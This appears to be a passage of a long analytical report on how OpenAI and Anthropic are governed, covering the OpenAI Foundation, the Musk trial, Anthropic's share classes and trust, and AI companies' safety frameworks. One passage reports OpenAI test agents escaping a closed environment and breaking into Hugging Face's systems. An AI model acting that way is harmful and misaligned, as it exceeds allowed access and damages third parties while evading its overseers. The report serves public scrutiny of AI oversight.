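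Most private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains this status, and Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies for it after the restructuring. If the 5% rule did apply, the Foundation would owe about $8.35 billion a year, some 200 times what it gave.

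The comparison for 2025 is also unfair to the Foundation, which started that year with about $14 million and got its stake only at the end of October. It can't pay a community group in unlisted shares, and nobody can build a competent grantmaking staff in two months. 2026 is a better test. In March of that year Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation and the company, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* at least $1 billion within a year for jobs, community programmes, curing diseases and "AI resilience", which means preparing society for AI's dangers.

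The Foundation seems to be keeping to this plan. The Chinese technology site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, about 0.6% of its $167 billion in assets, and had paid out several hundred million. The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience but hasn't said when it will spend the money. At its rate over those eight months, it would take about 17 years to approve that much.

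This would be an odd pace for a foundation that expected AI to change everything soon, and Not For Private Gain makes that criticism. But giving money away quickly doesn't mean giving it away well. GiveWell spent years building the staff and methods to direct less than half a billion dollars a year. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and was recruiting for more than 20 posts.

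To its credit, the OpenAI Foundation gave an early grant of $450,000 to PICO California, a network of community groups that belongs to a coalition campaigning against OpenAI's structure. The grant had no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and PICO told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would keep campaigning. The company has been less tolerant of its critics. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, to look for connections to Musk.

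In announcing the restructuring, Taylor wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and the more the nonprofit can spend on its philanthropic work. This is true, and Compartamos's charitable owners were in much the same position. If the safety committee delayed an important model and the company's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The directors could measure that loss, but not any harm the delay prevented.

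### Whether the nonprofit controls the company

OpenAI has consistently told its critics that advanced AI needs more capital than donors will give and that the nonprofit keeps the final say. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, "OpenAI started as a nonprofit, remains one today, and will continue to be one." That May, OpenAI (2025) had told California's attorney general that it was, and would remain, "fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

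OpenAI's need for capital is hard to dispute. Rivals with no charitable mission were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and if OpenAI had refused investors' money, it would probably have had little influence on how anyone built AGI. This justifies raising money but leaves open who decides when the money and the mission conflict. Most of the critics' evidence concerns that question.

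The two boards have nearly the same members. After the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, two of its 11 directors sat only on the Foundation's board. The other nine also sit on the company's board, which they are supposed to oversee as Foundation directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreement, calls having two separate directors the bare minimum, and the agreement required no more. The scorecard also lists directors' outside interests, including Altman's stakes, worth over $2 billion, in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

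A foundation can own a large company and still be independent of it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the maker of some of the world's best-selling diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Critics quoted by the Chronicle of Philanthropy point out that the foundation still has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation's safety committee consists of part-time directors. The Foundation has the power to halt the company's releases, but its chair, Taylor, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

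Critics also point to safety teams that OpenAI has closed. The *OpenAI Report Card*, citing a careers blog, lists four (Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness). In one place it dates all the closures after the change in the mission wording, but OpenAI disbanded the first two in 2024, before the restructuring. A closed team's work may also continue if its staff carry on elsewhere in the company. The closures are weaker evidence because outsiders don't know how many people worked on safety at OpenAI before and after them.

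The best evidence in OpenAI's favour came from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. Because delays cost money, accepting them is evidence of an organization's priorities. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the delays lasted days or months, which Kolter's account does not specify. OpenAI also shelved a model in September 2026 over its results in alignment tests, a decision best considered alongside its safety framework.

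The worst evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

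Whether to stop a test is surely a safety decision, so the directors' duty to consider only the mission should have covered it. But the engineers may have misjudged the danger, which could also happen at an organization devoted entirely to safety. Nobody has disclosed whether the safety committee knew about the warning signs. California has since sued both the company and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight. The state sued under unfair competition and nuisance law instead of trying to enforce the conditions of the restructuring.

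Financial pressure on OpenAI is about to grow. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November, no higher than two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. Once the company is listed, its share price will respond to such shortfalls within minutes, while the mission report comes out only once a year and may be late.

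### What the Musk trial decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business for private gain, and that Microsoft had helped them. Altman and Brockman replied that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

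After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find for OpenAI, on the ground that Musk had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI argued that the three-year limit on the charity claim had begun to run long before, since Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would accept its verdict.

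OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called this a substantive decision and told reporters that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization". The jury found only that Musk, a donor, had waited too long to sue. It did not decide whether OpenAI is mission-driven or had betrayed its mission, although Musk's lawyer, who plans to appeal, thought the evidence of betrayal was strong. The attorneys general can still enforce their own agreement, and any dispute over it would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

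## Anthropic: a benefit purpose, a trust and outside investors

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI's business, but it has never been a charity. Its seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the next year. Because they had no nonprofit to convert, they and their investors settled the terms themselves, without having to satisfy an attorney general.

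Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares sold for $83 in the initial public offering and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

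Most of the money from Anthropic's share sale went to the company. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, Anthropic was selling 97% of the shares on offer and existing shareholders were selling the rest. Unlike Compartamos, Anthropic can therefore argue that its sale pays for growth.

### The purpose and the case for revenue

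Anthropic states its benefit purpose in its certificate of incorporation. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained several versions of the certificate from Delaware, and Willison (2026) compared them. In 2021 the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 instead says "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the company gave the same purpose when it registered its shares in 2026.

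The change in wording made the purpose a little harder to measure. Someone could at least try to count technological improvements, while a long-term benefit may not appear for decades. But the new wording suits a company worried about catastrophe better than the old one did, and it is poor evidence of mission drift.

The word "develop", which is in both versions, probably matters more. Building advanced AI is part of Anthropic's purpose as well as a means to it, much as protecting land and water became part of the Nature Conservancy's. If the directors decided that humanity would be better off without Anthropic building new models, they would have to argue that stopping was a responsible way to develop and maintain AI. They might win that argument, but OpenAI addresses the possibility more directly in its Charter, where it promises to help another project that gets close to AGI first.

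Anthropic has warned about the dangers of AI more loudly than most of its rivals while building some of the most capable models. It justifies this by arguing that researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones available, to study the dangers that only such models have. Training those models costs billions of dollars, so the company needs customers and investors. It also argues that a company with leading models can influence how rivals and governments behave, while one that has fallen behind will be ignored. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, describes a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". Etsy described the relationship between its business and its social impact in almost the same words.

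Each step is plausible. The first is weaker than it looks, because researchers can study many safety problems on smaller models, though some behaviour probably appears only in the most capable ones. In the second step, revenue could turn from a means into the end. Anthropic needs enough revenue to stay at the frontier, and staying there costs more whenever a rival spends more, so the amount it needs has no upper limit. No one can tell from revenue growth whether Anthropic still wants the money for safety.

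To find that out, an outsider would need to know where the money goes and what the company turns down. If revenue is still a means, safety research should keep its share of staff and computing power as the company grows, and Anthropic should sometimes refuse profitable business. The third step also implies that rivals will move towards Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic instead relaxes its standards to keep up with them, its lead no longer serves the purpose that justified it.

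There is already some tension between the steps. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the company's registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for extra precautions for this kind of acceleration. On Mowshowitz's reading, the business now depends on one of the developments that the company was founded out of concern about.

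### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders did not think being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a PBC's directors may weigh the public interest against profit but are not answerable to anyone else for how they do it. The founders therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the right to elect some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money.

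The share sale added more layers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
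| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the holders of the F and A shares fill the other three. The founders have 50.1% of that vote, so they can choose all three if they agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of those three seats. Anthropic tells public investors that they will generally not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

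The founders control far more of the company than they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. A founder can give away 98% of those shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportion as those of the A shares, so public shareholders would decide the outcome.

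### Who can overrule whom

Suppose the founders want to release a new model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees cannot simply forbid the release, because Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They do get advance notice of certain major decisions, and can then press their four directors to vote against the founders and replace any who refuse. Four votes out of seven should be enough to stop the release. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to prevent this, because it gives them no vote on the Trust's directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which is right in this indirect sense.

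Mowshowitz also reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' class in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees could therefore decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees, much as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 by threatening to leave. A formal vote is more orderly than a mass resignation, and Anthropic's staff may well care about safety more than most. But many of them presumably own ordinary shares too, so their votes would also affect the value of their own savings.

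Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, according to a June article in Fortune (2026) on the work of the Harvard law scholar Jesse Fried. Fried nevertheless considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. In October, loops (2026) searched the company's certificate for this mechanism, did not find it, and concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it must be in the agreement that governs the Trust, which was not public. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees weak in practice, even if nobody drafting it intended that.

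The Trust has also been weaker in practice than on paper because it left a board seat empty. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and it had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie. For at least four months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the founders and investors. The Trust could have appointed someone at any time, and since choosing directors is its main job, the delay is hard to excuse.

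The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four of the five places are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

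The four trustees are capable and independent, and none needs Anthropic's approval. The company says the Trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter in a dispute over a dangerous model, because the trustees would have to judge technical evidence that comes mostly from the company.

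The Trust has one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation. Its single share carries no right to profits, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose nothing if delaying a model made the share price fall. But Anthropic's directors have only a PBC's usual duty to balance interests, without the stricter rule on safety decisions that the attorneys general secured at OpenAI.

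Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. If fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days, the F share disappears. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The Trust would become the most powerful body in the company. Until then, the founders also keep some influence over appointments. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. The company has used that exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee.

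### What the company measures

Investors can follow Anthropic's business closely. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the figures Anthropic added to the registration statement on 2 November.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47%, down from 144% |
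| Operating result | Loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million |
| Customers who brought in more than $1 million in the past year | Over 1,900 |
| Net revenue retention | About 900% |
| Commitments to future purchases and leases | About $895.4 billion |

Net revenue retention compares what customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year ago, so 900% means they are spending nine times as much.

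The last row is the most important for the company's mission. Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's total revenue would take about 13 years to cover it, even if the company paid no salaries. The sums are still rising, and the commitment to Google's cloud alone grew by $6.8 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment. If Anthropic earns less than it hoped, it will find it much harder to cut back than a young company usually would, because it has already promised to buy the computers. Slower growth has therefore become a threat to the company's survival, whatever its founders intended, and any safety measure that slows growth now has to be weighed against those bills.

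Anthropic does not depend on new investors as much as these figures suggest. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. It could survive a bad year with the proceeds of the share sale. But it could not pay for all the promised computing without many more years of growth, so its customers now have more influence over it than its shareholders do.

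Anthropic is much less definite about how it will measure the benefit to humanity. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), said that its governance leaves it wide leeway to decide. That is partly because Delaware law lets every PBC's board choose the standards for its own benefit statement. But the choice is unusually wide for an AI company. A company that sells spectacles can claim to help people in only a few ways, while AI executives have promised everything from a cure for cancer to general prosperity. Anthropic could choose the number of scientists who use Claude, for instance, a respectable measure that would also rise with sales. Veeva's benefit reports came to include several such numbers.

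Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people in Silicon Valley may be deceiving themselves. She told the Associated Press that they "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". If so, they may count each new customer as a benefit and see no need to measure benefits separately.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public. The word count is not very damning, because the purpose of a prospectus is to warn investors, and Anthropic did mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in it. Mowshowitz complains more specifically that the references to existential risk are brief, that most of the alignment problems sound like ordinary product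 faults, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and how much it would pay to avoid it. Lawyers have good reasons to write that way, but a company that expects to one day give up large profits for safety should want its shareholders to know that before they buy.

Anthropic warned investors in general terms that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", and that this could lower the value of their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that investors might pay less for a company with such a structure. They paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that the company had estimated two days earlier, and bid the price up by a third within hours. They may approve of the mission, but it seems at least as likely that they do not expect it to cost them much.

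### When the benefit becomes costly

Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic has already faced one such test in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was still unresolved when the company began the listing process in June.

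The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, or about four days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The designation was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away defence contractors and anyone else who wanted to stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, and the refusal may have won it some customers and recruits, but its leaders could not have counted on that when they refused. They knowingly angered a customer as powerful as the government just before a share sale, which makes this the best evidence that the company will risk losing business for a principle.

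But the principle concerned what customers may do with Claude. It did not require Anthropic to build a less capable model or release one later than a rival, which are the sacrifices that Anthropic's commercial argument makes hardest.

Anthropic and its founders have also promised to give away a great deal of stock. The company has put 846.8 million N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price, these shares were worth about $70 billion, more than 160 times what GiveWell directed to charities in its latest year. Each founder has pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion at the same price. The company also matches donations, which led to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

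Very few companies have given up anything comparable, and that deserves credit. The pledges make it less likely that the founders are motivated by money. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a gift of shares is worth more when the company grows faster. A founder who plans to spend $16 billion on malaria or AI safety research has a charitable reason to want a higher share price, just as Accion did when it sold its part of Compartamos. Anthropic's structure at least avoids giving the trustees the same motive, since the Public Benefit Fund's shares have no votes and the Trust does not depend on them for income.

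Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the public benefit corporation form is meant for cases like Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, which was too high for an ordinary company's directors to refuse. Anthropic's founders and trustees are better placed than almost anyone to turn down such a bid, but a company worth $1.5 trillion is unlikely to receive one. Its directors are more likely to face a series of smaller decisions when a competitor is a few weeks ahead, a safety team wants more time and the computing bill is due.

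Kreps doubts that the company's standards will hold under that sort of pressure. AI developers have made their models more careful about dangerous questions, she told the Associated Press, but they now compete with open Chinese models that are likely to answer anything. "Will they start to rethink some of those guardrails?" she asked. Anthropic's position on slowing down leaves room for the same doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the other measures it has discussed under the name "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. Anthropic may be right that slowing down alone would do little except put a less careful developer in front. But every developer can give that reason, and if they all act on it, none will slow down first.

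## Safety frameworks: test thresholds in place of a judgement of safety

Several AI developers foresaw that competition would make it hard to slow down, and they wrote safety frameworks in advance. These are published policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when a model fails a test. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and twelve companies now have one. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires one from its signatories.

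No single test can show that an AI model is safe, so a safety framework breaks the judgement of safety into steps that staff can carry out. The developer first names a danger, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger protections. Finally, it chooses tests to show whether a model has reached the threshold and decides how to respond if one has, such as by filtering the model's answers, tightening security or halting training.

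Setting a threshold in advance is much better than deciding after the model is finished, when the company has a launch date and a rival may have just released something better. Anthropic (2026) says its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, led it to build better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous questions and answers. It put them into use in May 2025. That work would have been easier to postpone without a written threshold.

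### One threshold, from danger to response

Anthropic's policy covers, among other dangers, the possibility that AI could speed up AI research, so that new dangers arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, sets the threshold at a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains how this threshold works and what it replaced.

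A safety framework that lists specific dangers can miss others. Version 3.0 covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, and automated research. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and a promise to keep assessing cyber operations, without explaining why. Five months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic may still think hacking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company's August risk report still left cyber attacks out of its main dangers.

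AI progress has no natural unit, so the threshold is less exact than it sounds. A developer could measure progress by benchmark scores or by the computing power needed to reach a given score, and the two measures can give different results. An earlier version of the policy had a more concrete threshold, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic has revised the policy since February, and Mowshowitz reports that by August its threshold definitions had become more detailed.

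The tests are even harder to get right. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and found that the survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart.

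Anthropic describes a similar problem in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a trial finishes.

The response may also be too weak for the danger. Under the previous version, if a model could do the entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, if a model reaches the automated research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans that it says are not "hard commitments". A stronger response can fail unnoticed. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap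 in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months.

A company could therefore follow its framework faithfully and still build a model that is too dangerous, if the danger was not on its list, the tests missed it or the response was inadequate. This is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

### The promise to pause

The most demanding response in Anthropic's original policy was to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

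Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, which is also its argument for staying at the frontier. The company had hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Later models also needed some protections that no single company could provide. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which says that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

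Williams and Freund also report the argument most relevant to goal displacement. In it, Anthropic in effect admitted that its own policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who had argued for hits-based giving, led the work on version 3.0. This version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing protections and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also promised to try to match any competitor whose protections were more effective, if it could do so at similar cost.

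Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over binding commitments. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people now expect the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

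The old promise was weaker than those employees had suggested. A footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to think it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep one it would not follow. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a risk report which calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model will get much less attention. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

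Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, but it already had competitors in 2023. It has since learned that governments act slowly and that tests settle fewer arguments than it had hoped, which are good reasons to revise a policy. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to pause. As with the Nature Conservancy's mission statement, the decision to examine is the decision to rewrite, which Anthropic at least explained at length.

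### Changes that companies did not announce

Companies make many smaller changes to their frameworks that readers can easily miss. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, 43 texts in total. Nine of these were files that a company had replaced without a new version number. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven companies that had published at least two labelled versions.

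Zhu broke the frameworks into individual commitments and traced each one from the earlier version to the later one, which produced 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, who had to act, how firm the promise was or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then considered whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve pairs of versions.

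| Change to a commitment | Number | Clearly announced | Partly announced or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 57 | 130 (70%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 26 | 28 (52%) |
| Added | 151 | 57 | 94 (62%) |
| All | 392 | 140 | 252 (64%) |

The 64% includes 134 changes where the company mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. The other 118 changes, or 30% of the total, were not mentioned at all. The 30% figure is a fairer measure of how often companies said nothing, but partial announcements can mislead too. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research had referred to "substantially accelerating" progress and gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the doubling and the dates, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

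The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated those commitments.

Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy that shows every change, but it did not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, of which Anthropic clearly announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The announcement covered the pause but did not mention that Anthropic had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger protections.

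California's law has required companies to justify material changes since January 2026, but it has had no obvious effect on how clearly they announce them. Companies did not clearly announce 60% of changes in the three pairs completed before then and 67% in the five completed afterwards. A company can explain why it revised a policy without listing what it changed.

Companies were quieter about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. Zhu notes that this fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, but does not claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. The people who write the announcements may simply be proud of what they have added.

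The numbers depend heavily on judgement. A version of Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it, but no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The AI coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether a company had fully or only partly announced it. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments lowers the main figure from 64% to 49%. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other regulated industries. A count gives the loss of a promise to pause the same weight as the loss of a minor reporting duty.

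### Scoring the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and took a weighted average. The median company scored 18%. A company that matched the best commitment any company made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

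In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for evidence that companies had kept their promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies had signed eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% before the team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%.

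Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Safety framework | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The gap between the columns mostly reflects how demanding the criteria were. Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, while Wang and colleagues gave full credit for the minimum they thought defensible. The companies rank in a similar order in both columns, so the scores probably reflect a real difference between them, though perhaps only in how much effort each puts into its safety documents.

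Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. No company scored as much as 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The scores can also show when a company has weakened its commitments. xAI promised in its February 2025 framework that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted publications, and its scores fell.

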